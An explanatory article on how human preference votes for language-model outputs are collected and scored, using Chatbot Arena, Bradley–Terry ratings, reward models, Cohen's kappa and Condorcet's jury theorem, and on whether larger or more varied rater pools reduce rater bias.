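# Human preference judgements of language-model outputs, and whether wider rater pools reduce rater bias

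## How people's preferences become a score for a language model

A human preference judgement is a person's verdict on which of two or more language-model outputs is best, or on how good a single output is. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, collect millions of these judgements to rank models and train new ones. A rater is anyone who gives a judgement, such as a paid worker, a volunteer voting on a website or a user clicking a button under an answer. The rater pool is the set of people whose judgements are used in an evaluation.

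Raters make mistakes, and their habits and preferences also pull their judgements away from what an evaluation is meant to measure. A popular remedy is to widen the pool by recruiting more raters or more varied ones, though these two approaches may not reduce the same errors. How much either can help depends partly on the exact question raters answer and the formula that turns their answers into a score.

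### Why people judge the answers

Many tests for language models need no rater. A computer can check multiple-choice answers against a key or run code to see whether it works. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the best-known voting platform, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued that such tests miss much of what people do with chatbots, because real conversations are open-ended and the test questions have fixed answers. A fixed set of questions also leaks into training data over time, and a high score may then show only that the model was trained on the questions. Many requests, such as one for a condolence letter, have no single correct answer to put in a key.

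The chipmaker NVIDIA, which offers developers a tool for running such votes, makes the same distinction. It advises using a metric instead of human judgements when there is a known answer and the metric can measure how close an output is to it.

How useful a vote is as evidence depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. That could be which answer is correct, which one this particular user wanted, or which one most people in some population would choose. A single vote can be good evidence of what the user wanted but nearly worthless as evidence of which answer is correct.

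### Forms of judgement

An absolute rating is a grade for one output, say from 1 to 7. It records how good the output was, but people use scales differently. A rater's tendency to score everything high or low is called severity. Suppose one rater rarely goes above 4 and another rarely goes below it. If the strict rater grades model A and the lenient one grades model B, then B scores higher even if the outputs are equally good.

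The design of a paired comparison almost guarantees that a rater's severity has no effect. The rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a harsh rater who would have taken two points off both still picks the same one. Chiang and colleagues chose pairs for roughly this reason, since they found it hard to hold a large crowd to a consistent grading rubric. Pairs do not remove individual taste, a rater's stable liking for particular kinds of output. Someone who likes short answers will tend to favour the shorter of the two, and this taste does not cancel out as severity does, because it helps only one answer.

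Pairwise choices also lose information. A slight preference counts the same as a strong one, and a rater who must choose A or B cannot report seeing no difference. NVIDIA's tool recovers some of this information with a five-step scale, which runs from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. Raters can also mark both outputs as bad or skip the match. Chatbot Arena has kept to a simpler set of options: a vote for either answer, "tie" and "both are bad". The last two distinguish a user who finds both answers excellent from one who finds both useless. A tie between two models that both correctly name the capital of France reveals little about which is stronger in general.

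Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath each reply, which give an absolute rating with only two grades. These ratings cost the developer almost nothing and come from people with real tasks, unlike most paid ratings. But users have no second answer to compare with, so differences in their severity fully affect the ratings, and the people who click may differ from those who don't.

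### One vote in Arena

Chatbot Arena began in April 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company, LMArena, which changed its name to Arena in January 2026. Anyone can use the site for free, and the voting process has changed little.

Say a user asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, suitable for a ten-year-old. The site draws two models and shows their answers side by side, unnamed and in random left-right order. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, at least one model must be publicly available, but the other may be an unreleased model that its developer is testing under a code name. The user votes for an answer or keeps chatting with both models until one seems better. The names appear only after the vote, and the site then draws a new pair for the next prompt.

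Anonymity matters because a voter who knows that an answer came from a famous company may well judge the company instead of the answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the official ranking only if the models were still anonymous when the user voted. Users can also choose two named models to compare, but those votes don't count towards the leaderboard. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker by name.

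None of these steps tests the voter, who writes the question and judges the answers without a rubric or any requirement to check facts. This design is reasonable for measuring something like what the user wanted, but it is a good deal weaker for measuring correctness.

By January 2024 the platform had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November 2026 ranks 427 models using 9,241,799 votes. The site also ranks models for web development, search, images and video. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in June 2026 that the whole platform had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million visitors a month. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that by October the company was claiming tens of millions of monthly visitors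 and was valued at $3.1 billion.

The 90,000 users in the 2024 data averaged fewer than three conversations each. Chiang and colleagues compare their data with an earlier dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which 143 people produced about 339,000 conversations, or nearly 2,400 each. One rater's taste can affect the result in a pool of 143, but hardly can among 90,000 occasional voters. However, the larger pool provides far too little data on each voter to learn their taste.

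### From votes to scores

Votes on pairs do not yet make a ranking. Most of the 427 models have met only some of the others, and a model that drew weak opponents would look strong on its plain win rate. Arena handles this with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system a single strength and derives every win probability from the difference between two strengths. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

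P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If A and B have equal strengths, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as A's strength increases relative to B's. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two strengths, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change it. The analyst therefore has to fix one point on the scale by convention.

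Leaderboards usually stretch these strengths onto the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings, where the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score)/400))

For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the win probability is 1/1.56, or about 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

A computer searches for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. If A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C, the fit places A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. It then predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if no user ever saw the two together. Leaderboards of hundreds of models are feasible because not every pair has to be compared. However, the method assumes that one number per model can describe the preferences of everyone who votes, which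 can be false when voters want different things.

The gaps between the top models are small. In November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of the runner-up, which corresponds to winning about 51% of their meetings. The model in fifteenth place had 1,493 points, and the leader should beat it about 55% of the time. If a superficial feature won a model 5 extra votes in every 100 against an equally good rival, its win rate would rise from 50% to 55%. That is worth about 35 points, roughly the gap between first and fifteenth place, so even a small bias can rearrange the leaderboard. Arena also publishes scores with style control, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting.

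Ties need a rule too, since the basic formula has only winners and losers. In the Hugging Face discussion thread *Human level representation?*, a contributor quoted early Arena code that counted both "tie" and "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Half a win each draws the two scores closer together, and the effect was the same whether the user found both answers excellent or useless. More generally, Bradley–Terry scores are relative, so they could stay the same even if every model became worse by the same amount.

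Arena's early leaderboards used the Elo method, which adjusts two models' scores after each contest between them, so the final scores depend on the order in which the votes arrive. In December 2023 the platform switched to fitting all the votes at once. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that it did so because, if true strengths exist, scores fitted to all the votes converge to them as votes accumulate, while Elo's running scores do not.

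There is some dispute about how well this works when some models have many more votes than others. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test in which researchers fitted several rating systems to part of two crowdsourced datasets and checked the rankings against win rates in the rest. Bradley–Terry was accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons, and Glicko, a system from e-sports, gave the most consistent results. Arena reweights the votes so that pairs the site shows often do not dominate the fit, and it describes the resulting scores as unbiased however it samples the models. Reweighting should stop the choice of pairings from biasing the scores, though the score of a model with few votes will still be uncertain. "Unbiased" here refers only to how models are paired, so the scores can still depend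 on who votes and what they like.

Since November 2025, Arena has shown a rank spread beside each score, which gives the best and worst rank a model could plausibly hold. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. These intervals narrow as votes come in because they measure the random error in a finite number of votes. If most voters overrate long answers, more votes from the same crowd will narrow the interval around a score that includes the overrating.

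### When the same judgements train a model

Preference judgements also shape language models, most directly through a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and estimates, as a single number, how much a rater would like the answer. To train it, developers collect pairs in which a rater chose one answer over another, and they adjust the reward model until the chosen answers tend to score higher. The usual formula is again Bradley–Terry, but each strength now belongs to a single answer instead of a whole system. The language model being trained then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to favour higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Some methods skip the reward model and fit the language model directly to the raters' choices.

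Training could turn a mild bias among raters into a nearly fixed trait of the language model. Suppose that raters who face two equally good answers pick the longer one 60% of the time. To match their choices, the reward model has to give the longer answer a bonus of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Suppose also that the language model initially writes long and short answers equally often. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of a long answer by e^(bonus/penalty weight). If the weight is 1, the trained model writes the long answer 60% of the time, matching the raters. If the weight is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the model writes the long answer about 98% of the time. Real training runs are messier and may not reach this optimum.

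Evaluation and training also overlap. LMArena, the company that runs Arena, gives developers who test unreleased models there conversation data to help improve those models. It also lets them test several variants before a release, so a developer can pick the variant that voters liked best even if it never trains on their votes. In a June 2025 post, LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release.

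### Measuring agreement between raters

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who judge the same pair of answers choose the same one. Researchers can't measure it from Arena's ordinary votes, because each user writes a new prompt and almost nobody else judges the same two answers. They have to deliberately give the same items to several raters.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can mislead badly when one verdict is much more common than the other. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa:

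κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each gave every rating in the same overall proportion as before but ignored the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Two raters might compare a new model with an old one on two sets of 100 pairs of answers, with each rater picking the new model 90 times in the first set and 50 times in the second.

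| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick the new model | 82 | 42 |
| Both pick the old model | 2 | 42 |
| They disagree | 16 | 16 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

For the first set, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.11. Raw agreement is the same in both columns, but the raters in the first set agree only slightly more often than two people who click "new" nine times in ten without reading. Published agreement rates need this check. Chiang and colleagues found that Arena voters and experts agreed on 73% to 83% of a sample of battles, but the stronger model won 76% to 89% of those battles, depending on who judged, so chance would have produced a good part of the agreement.

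Careful raters can also produce a low kappa. Suppose the new model's answer really was better in all 100 pairs of the first set. Each rater was then right 90 times out of 100, but kappa is still 0.11 because the set contains almost no variation for the raters to agree about. It is therefore risky to compare kappas between datasets in which one side wins at very different rates.

Kappa also doesn't measure whether the raters are right. Two people who always choose the longer answer will agree perfectly and have a kappa of 1, provided the longer answer sometimes comes from the new model and sometimes from the old one.

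## What rater bias is, and the argument that more raters reduce it

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong, so agreement doesn't show how far their judgements are from the target (what the evaluation should measure). Whether adding raters brings the judgements closer to the target depends on the kind of error the raters make.

### The parts of a rating

Take the request for an explanation of the blue sky for a ten-year-old. Suppose one model's answer is long, neatly laid out and worth 5.0 on a seven-point scale, and a rater called Maya gives it 4.2. (Real scales rarely allow decimals, but they make the arithmetic easier.) Her rating might break down as follows:

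rating = quality + shared bias + severity + individual taste + noise

4.2 = 5.0 + 0.3 − 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.2

Quality is the score the answer deserves, given the target. The neat layout impresses most raters more than it should, which adds a shared bias of 0.3. Maya's severity takes 0.8 off everything she rates. Her individual taste for short answers takes off another 0.5 because this one is long. The last 0.2 is noise, which would not recur if she rated the answer again. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which models the errors people make when they predict another group's judgements, attributes such noise to fatigue, rounding and moment-to-moment variability.

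Severity, taste and noise are defined to average zero over the whole population of possible raters. If those raters on average score an answer 0.3 too high, that 0.3 counts as shared bias.

Whether a preference that raters share counts as bias depends on what the ratings are meant to measure. A fondness for neat layout is a bias if they are meant to measure how well a ten-year-old would understand the answer, but part of the answer's quality if they are meant to measure what these raters prefer. The ratings are identical in both cases, so separating shared bias from quality requires outside evidence, such as a quiz for children who have read the answer.

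Psychometricians, who study measurement by tests and ratings, have long fitted models with some of these parts. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to human ratings of summaries, where the log-odds of a rater giving the next grade up are the summary's quality minus the rater's severity, adjusted for the aspect under review and the step between grades. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which studies language models as raters of hate speech, adds a correction for each combination of rater and survey item, which is close to individual taste. Separating taste from noise requires the same rater to judge the same thing more than once, which few evaluations ask for.

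The personal parts of a score can be much larger than the differences between models. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators scored emojis that language models produced for a set of sentences. Among the random sources of variation, the annotators' general severity accounted for 29% of the variance, their differing reactions to particular sentences for 23% and residual noise for 33%. The choice of model explained only 0.7% of the total variation in scores. Dropping one annotator changed the winning model in two cases out of three, and one model ranged from first place to last. This case is extreme because the models barely differed, but the top models on a leaderboard also have similar scores.

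### What averaging removes

Suppose K raters score the same answer independently and an analyst averages their ratings. If each rater's error has variance σ², the sum of the K independent errors has variance Kσ². Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K², so the average error has variance σ²/K. Averaging reduces the variance from severity, taste and noise in this way, but it leaves the shared bias at 0.3 because that bias is the same in every rating.

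The typical error, in the root-mean-square sense, is then

√(shared bias² + σ²/K)

where σ is the standard deviation of severity, taste and noise together. With a shared bias of 0.3 and σ = 1.0, the errors are as follows. The last column gives the chance that a standard 95% confidence interval around the average contains the true quality, if the personal errors follow a bell curve.

| Raters (K) | Typical error | Chance that the interval contains the true quality |
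|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 94% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.44 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.32 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | about 0% |

The first few raters reduce the error a great deal. After about 11, the shared bias makes up most of the squared error, and no number of raters brings the typical error below 0.30. The last column gets worse because the interval narrows around the wrong value. The average of 1,000 ratings is more accurate than the average of three, but an analyst who trusts its interval will be more misled about its accuracy.

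Collecting more ratings from the same people is not the same as recruiting more people. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and other psychologists developed in the 1960s and 1970s, splits the variance of scores by source and works out how each part shrinks as a study grows. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* applies it to AI evaluation. If K raters each judge every model on the same N items, the error variance that matters for comparing models is

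(model × item)/N + (model × rater)/K + remainder/(N × K)

The first term covers models that do well on particular items. The middle term covers raters who like a particular model's style, and only a larger K reduces it. Ten thousand verdicts from Maya would still reflect one person's liking for short answers. Severity does not appear because a strict rater who grades every model lowers all the scores equally. Severity matters when deciding whether a model deserves a 5, but hardly matters when deciding only which model is better.

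### One rater, two answers

A paired comparison removes a rater's severity but not her taste, as Maya's numbers illustrate. Suppose she also sees a short answer of the same quality, 5.0. It gets no layout bonus, her taste adds 0.3, and there is no noise.

Long answer: 5.0 + 0.3 − 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 4.2

Short answer: 5.0 + 0 − 0.8 + 0.3 + 0 = 4.5

Maya picks the short answer by a margin of 0.3. If she were not strict at all, the two scores would be 5.0 and 5.3, so the margin and her choice would stay the same. Her taste does affect her choice, because without it she would have picked the long answer.

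The shared bias doesn't cancel either, unless both answers have the favoured feature. Two equally neat answers would each gain 0.3, and the comparison would be fair. But if one model always writes neat answers and an equally good rival never does, the neat model wins about 62% of the votes, assuming the personal part of the margin varies among voters with a standard deviation of 1.0. On Arena's scale, that is a lead of more than 80 points, over twice the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. Adding voters would only make the 62% estimate more precise.

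### When raters make the same mistakes

The rule that variance falls as 1/K assumes independent errors. Voters on a platform like Arena do not see each other's votes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that even secret votes can be correlated through common causes, such as shared evidence, language or concepts. For example, if many voters learned the same misconception at school about how light scatters, they will miss a confident but false claim that repeats it, without influencing one another.

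Suppose every pair of raters has errors with correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then σ²(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K instead of σ²/K. The pool is as precise as a smaller number of independent raters, its effective number:

effective number = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With 100 raters and ρ = 0.1, this is 100/10.9, or about 9. With 1,000 raters it is only 9.9, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the problem for estimates in general and called the upper limits "remarkably low".

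This ceiling is equivalent to the floor of 0.30 in the earlier example. If the shared bias is +0.3 on half the answers and −0.3 on the other half, any two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.09/1.09, or about 0.083, purely because of that bias. A hundred raters then count as about 11 independent raters, and the typical error is 0.32, as in the table.

A wider pool can mean more raters or more varied raters, and the formula gives different results for each. Suppose an evaluator has 100 raters and ρ = 0.1. Recruiting 100 more of the same kind raises the effective number from 9.2 to 9.6. If the evaluator instead replaces some of the original raters with people who make different mistakes, and ρ falls to 0.05, the effective number rises to about 17. Varying the pool can therefore reduce error more than adding similar raters, but only when the errors differ between kinds of people. It would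 not remove a bias towards neat layout if everyone shared it.

The formula should use the correlation between raters' errors, which limits how much adding raters helps. It is easy to use the correlation between their ratings by mistake. Two good raters will give similar ratings because some answers are better than others, and that similarity is not a defect. Measuring the correlation between errors requires an independent standard for what the right rating was.

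Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated the correlation between judges' errors for people and language models that judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The datasets had labels from 100 people per item, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. Nine language models counted as only about two independent judges, while ten human labels drawn from each item's pool counted as four to six. By the formula, the human result implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 and a ceiling of 6 to 12 independent raters, so 0.1 is not pessimistic. The true ceiling may well be lower, because a mistake made by most of the 100 people became the "correct" label and was not counted as an error.

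### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known mathematical case for large groups concerns votes rather than averages. The French mathematician Condorcet published it in 1785, and *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives a modern statement. Voters choose by simple majority between two options, one of which is correct. Both options are equally likely to be correct beforehand, and each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others.

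For an odd number of voters K, the probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every h from (K + 1)/2 to K, of

C(K, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(K − h)

where C(K, h) is the number of ways to choose which h voters are right. With three voters and p = 0.6, either exactly two are right (3 × 0.36 × 0.4 = 0.432) or all three are (0.216), which gives 0.648. Larger groups do better:

| Voters | Majority right if p = 0.6 | Majority right if p = 0.45 |
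|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The right-hand column shows the less famous half of the theorem. Shapley and Grofman write in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* that when p is below one half, the group becomes less likely to choose correctly as it grows. This is because the share of correct votes settles near p as voters are added, and under majority rule the correct option loses with any share below half.

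Sensible voters can still have a probability as low as 0.45 of choosing the better answer. Suppose the short blue-sky answer is better by 0.17 points, but every voter scores the long one 0.3 points too high because of its neat layout. The long answer then seems better by 0.13 points to a voter with no particular taste. If the personal part of the margin again has a standard deviation of 1.0, about 45% of voters choose the better answer, and a majority of 101 does so only 16% of the time. Averaging the scores would leave the 0.3-point error unchanged, but majority voting lets this small bias determine the result most of the time.

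Grofman and colleagues report a version of the theorem for voters of unequal ability, in which a very large group is almost certainly right as long as its members' average probability of being right stays above one half. In a small panel, however, the majority can be less accurate than the best member. If someone who is right 90% of the time is joined by two independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. It would take about 40 of the weaker voters on their own to match the strong one.

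A large crowd can be wrong on many questions even if its voters are right more than half the time on average. Suppose each voter is right with probability 0.9 on 80% of questions, but with probability only 0.3 on the other 20%, which are misleading. A single voter is then right 78% of the time. The majority of a very large crowd is right on nearly all the ordinary questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy approaches 80%. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a crowd's accuracy tends towards the probability that the facts it relies on favour the right answer, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. In model evaluation, the misleading questions would be those where the worse answer has the features that voters overrate.

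*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews the large literature on correlated votes. Boland and colleagues showed in 1989 that one highly influential source can cap a group's accuracy however many people vote. If most voters follow the source, the majority is right about as often as the source is. Ladha showed in 1992 that negative correlation has the opposite effect, because one voter's mistake then tends to coincide with another's correct choice. More recently, Pivato found that large electorates can still be reliable when the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. Large groups can therefore be reliable despite some dependence between votes, provided it stays fairly local, as when friends influence each other but no single source influences everyone.

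Disagreement among raters does not by itself show that the majority vote is unreliable. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers end up on each side in about 61% of cases. The calculation applies to human raters as well. Unanimity is good evidence when raters' errors are independent, but much weaker evidence when they are not, because raters who share a mistake can also agree unanimously.

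### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement would give the same result if repeated with other raters or items. Validity is the degree to which it captures what it should. Stanford AIMS Lab illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but not accurate.

More raters reliably buy reliability. If the ratings of two raters correlate at r across a set of answers, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of K raters:

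reliability = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

With r = 0.3, reliability is 0.81 for ten raters and 0.98 for a hundred. Reliability equals the effective number of raters multiplied by r, and it rises with r even though the effective number falls. Both agreement on real quality and a shared liking for neat layout raise r, so a score with a reliability of 0.98 could still mostly measure layout. Low reliability is still informative, because a score that changes with the choice of raters can't be a good measure of anything about the model. The emoji study's generalizability coefficient, a measure of this kind, was only 0.34.

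A change of design can sometimes turn a shared bias into noise. If raters tend to favour the answer on the left, always putting the same model there would give it an advantage that no number of votes could remove. Arena assigns the sides at random, so the preference sometimes helps a model and sometimes hurts it, and the effect averages out as votes accumulate. Length can't be randomised in this way because it is part of the answer.

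### The argument in five premises

The case for wider pools can now be set out in a form that allows each step to be tested.

1. The raters judge a common target.
2. There are enough of them.
3. Their errors are not mostly shared.
4. The pool covers the relevant population.
5. The combining rule adds no bias of its own.

If all five premises hold, the combined judgement should be close to the target, and usually closer than a small or narrow pool's would be. Each premise can hold partly, and they fail in quite different ways, but a pool that falls somewhat short on several can still be useful.

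If raters have no common target, it is unclear what counts as an error. The jury theorem requires one option to be correct before anyone votes. If programmers want only code and beginners want an explanation, their disagreement is not an error that averaging should remove, and the average may describe an answer that neither group wants. An evaluator can restore a common target by asking which answer most users would prefer, since that is a fact about the users, but the result does not guarantee that the preferred answer is correct.

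The simplest problem is having too few raters. The result then depends on who happened to take part, as it did with the three emoji annotators, and recruiting more people of the same kind solves this. The number needed depends on how much raters vary and how small a difference between models the evaluator wants to detect.

Errors that raters share are worse than independent ones because adding raters makes them harder to notice. The average stops improving while its confidence interval keeps shrinking, and a majority vote can become steadily more likely to pick the wrong answer. The premise that raters err independently is probably the hardest to check in practice, since agreement among raters doesn't show whether they share an error.

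A pool that misses part of the relevant population has sampling bias. Individual tastes cancel out across the whole population, but they may not cancel out within the pool. If Maya's preference for short answers is common among volunteers and rare among ordinary users, it acts as a shared bias in this pool, and recruiting ten times as many volunteers will reproduce that bias more precisely instead of reducing it.

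The rule for combining judgements can introduce error even when nothing is wrong with the raters. Suppose 60 people find answer A better by 0.1 points and 40 find B better by 1.0. A majority vote picks A, while the average rating favours B by 0.34. If the target is average benefit to users, the majority vote picks the wrong answer, and a larger pool with the same proportions would do the same.

Hiring more raters of the same kind helps only by increasing their number. Hiring a more varied group can also fill gaps in coverage and make the raters' errors less alike, though it may weaken the assumption that they are all trying to judge the same thing. Physics teachers, parents and ten-year-olds judging an explanation of why the sky is blue will share fewer mistakes than physics teachers alone, but they are also less likely to want the same things from the explanation.

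## When raters disagree: mistakes or different preferences

The argument for wider pools is based on the assumption that raters judge outputs by the same standard. Vote counts can look the same whether some raters make mistakes in applying a shared standard or raters want different things, so researchers have had to study individual disagreements to find out why they occur.

### What raters disagree about

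Most public preference datasets give only one verdict per pair, because one person judged it or the publisher merged several verdicts. For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual verdicts behind the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four raters compared each pair and could call a tie or mark a slight or strong preference. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), two of the four were crowdworkers and two were experts who had passed a screening. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences by subtraction, treating a gap of 1 as slight and a gap of 2 or more as strong.

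They counted a pair as diverging if the raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a strong preference. This was true of about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some raters strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. A weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of the distance between the two verdicts, was low for both datasets, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

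Ordinary mistakes could produce a lot of divergence too. Suppose one answer in every pair really is better, and each of four raters independently picks the wrong one 12% of the time. All four then agree on about 60% of pairs (0.88⁴ + 0.12⁴) and split on the other 40%. This calculation ignores ties and the strength of preferences, but it shows that a divergence rate near 39% doesn't prove that raters want different things. A low kappa doesn't prove it either, because careless raters and raters with different tastes both lower kappa.

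Zhang and colleagues therefore read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. Each column below adds up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
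| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. In HelpSteer2, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. Both answers were reasonable readings of the request. One described itself in the first person as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

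Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' errors. That is plausible, but their method can't establish it, because they inferred the causes from the texts instead of asking the raters. If a rater misclicked on a pair with one long and one short answer, someone looking for an explanation would probably attribute the disagreement to length. The errors in the last row are errors in the answers, such as invented facts, which some raters may have noticed and others missed. They had no category for careless raters. The researchers also had some trouble agreeing with each other, with a kappa just under 0.6 when three of them classified the same 50 fresh pairs from each dataset.

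### How reward models handle a split

Training a reward model largely erases the disagreement, whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs of answers. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2 scores that combined the raters' verdicts. On average, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when no rater opposed the majority's choice, 1.34 points apart when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 points apart when most raters called a tie. It therefore treated strongly divided pairs more like clear wins than like ties.

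Majority voting is partly responsible, since it turns a 4–0 vote and a 3–1 vote into the same result. But training on every individual verdict did not solve the problem. The researchers tested whether a small gap between two answers' scores identified the pairs that strongly divided raters. On a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1, their standard reward models got 0.44 to 0.49. Models that predict a spread of scores for each answer, instead of a single number, got 0.58 to 0.65 when trained on the full range of verdicts, and they predicted which answer raters preferred about as well as the standard models did. A modest part of the disagreement is therefore predictable from the text of the answers.

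Model judges, which are language models used in place of human raters, were just as decisive. The one that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 76% of the strongly divided MultiPref pairs, compared with 73% of the pairs on which raters agreed. When raters were split over whether a model should have refused a request, the judge favoured the answer that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A model will therefore lose points if it refuses whenever a sizeable minority of people would want it to, even though raters disagree about whether it should refuse.

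### Asking the same rater twice

A more direct way to separate noise from lasting preferences is to show raters the same pair again. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what this can reveal. Suppose 100 anonymous raters must choose between two answers and the vote is 50–50. There are at least three possible explanations:

- Every rater's choice is random and would often change on another day.
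- Half the raters always prefer the first answer and half always prefer the second.
- Every rater thinks the answers are tied and guesses because the form has no tie button.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, however many votes the evaluator collects. Repeated judgements can identify the second case, because its raters never contradict themselves, while in the other two they do so half the time. A tie button then separates the first case from the third. In general, if D is the probability that two verdicts on a pair differ,

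D(two different raters) − D(same rater, asked twice) = τ/2

where τ measures lasting disagreement. Each rater has an average leaning, from −1 for always choosing the second answer to +1 for always choosing the first, and τ is the variance of these leanings across raters. If two different raters disagree 40% of the time and a single rater switches 25% of the time, then lasting differences account for 15 of the 40 percentage points. The formula assumes that a rater's two verdicts are independent apart from that leaning, so a rater who remembers the first verdict and repeats it would make the lasting part look too large. The researchers tested their results only on simulated data.

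A switching rate of 25% is realistic. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites a study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

Some raters may have no preference to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who scored the same exchange three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, the user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help. The researchers call such a response a non-attitude, a term from research on opinion surveys, where people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. They collected 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 of them as non-attitudes. In another 14, they thought the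 rater had formed a preference on the spot and could easily have formed a different one. These proportions describe only the cases with large differences, and depend on the researchers' view of which exchanges people could have a preference about.

This kind of instability may not average out. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency shifts ratings in one direction. But part of the gap could come from the scale's upper limit, because a rater who thinks most prompts deserve 95 can err much further down than up.

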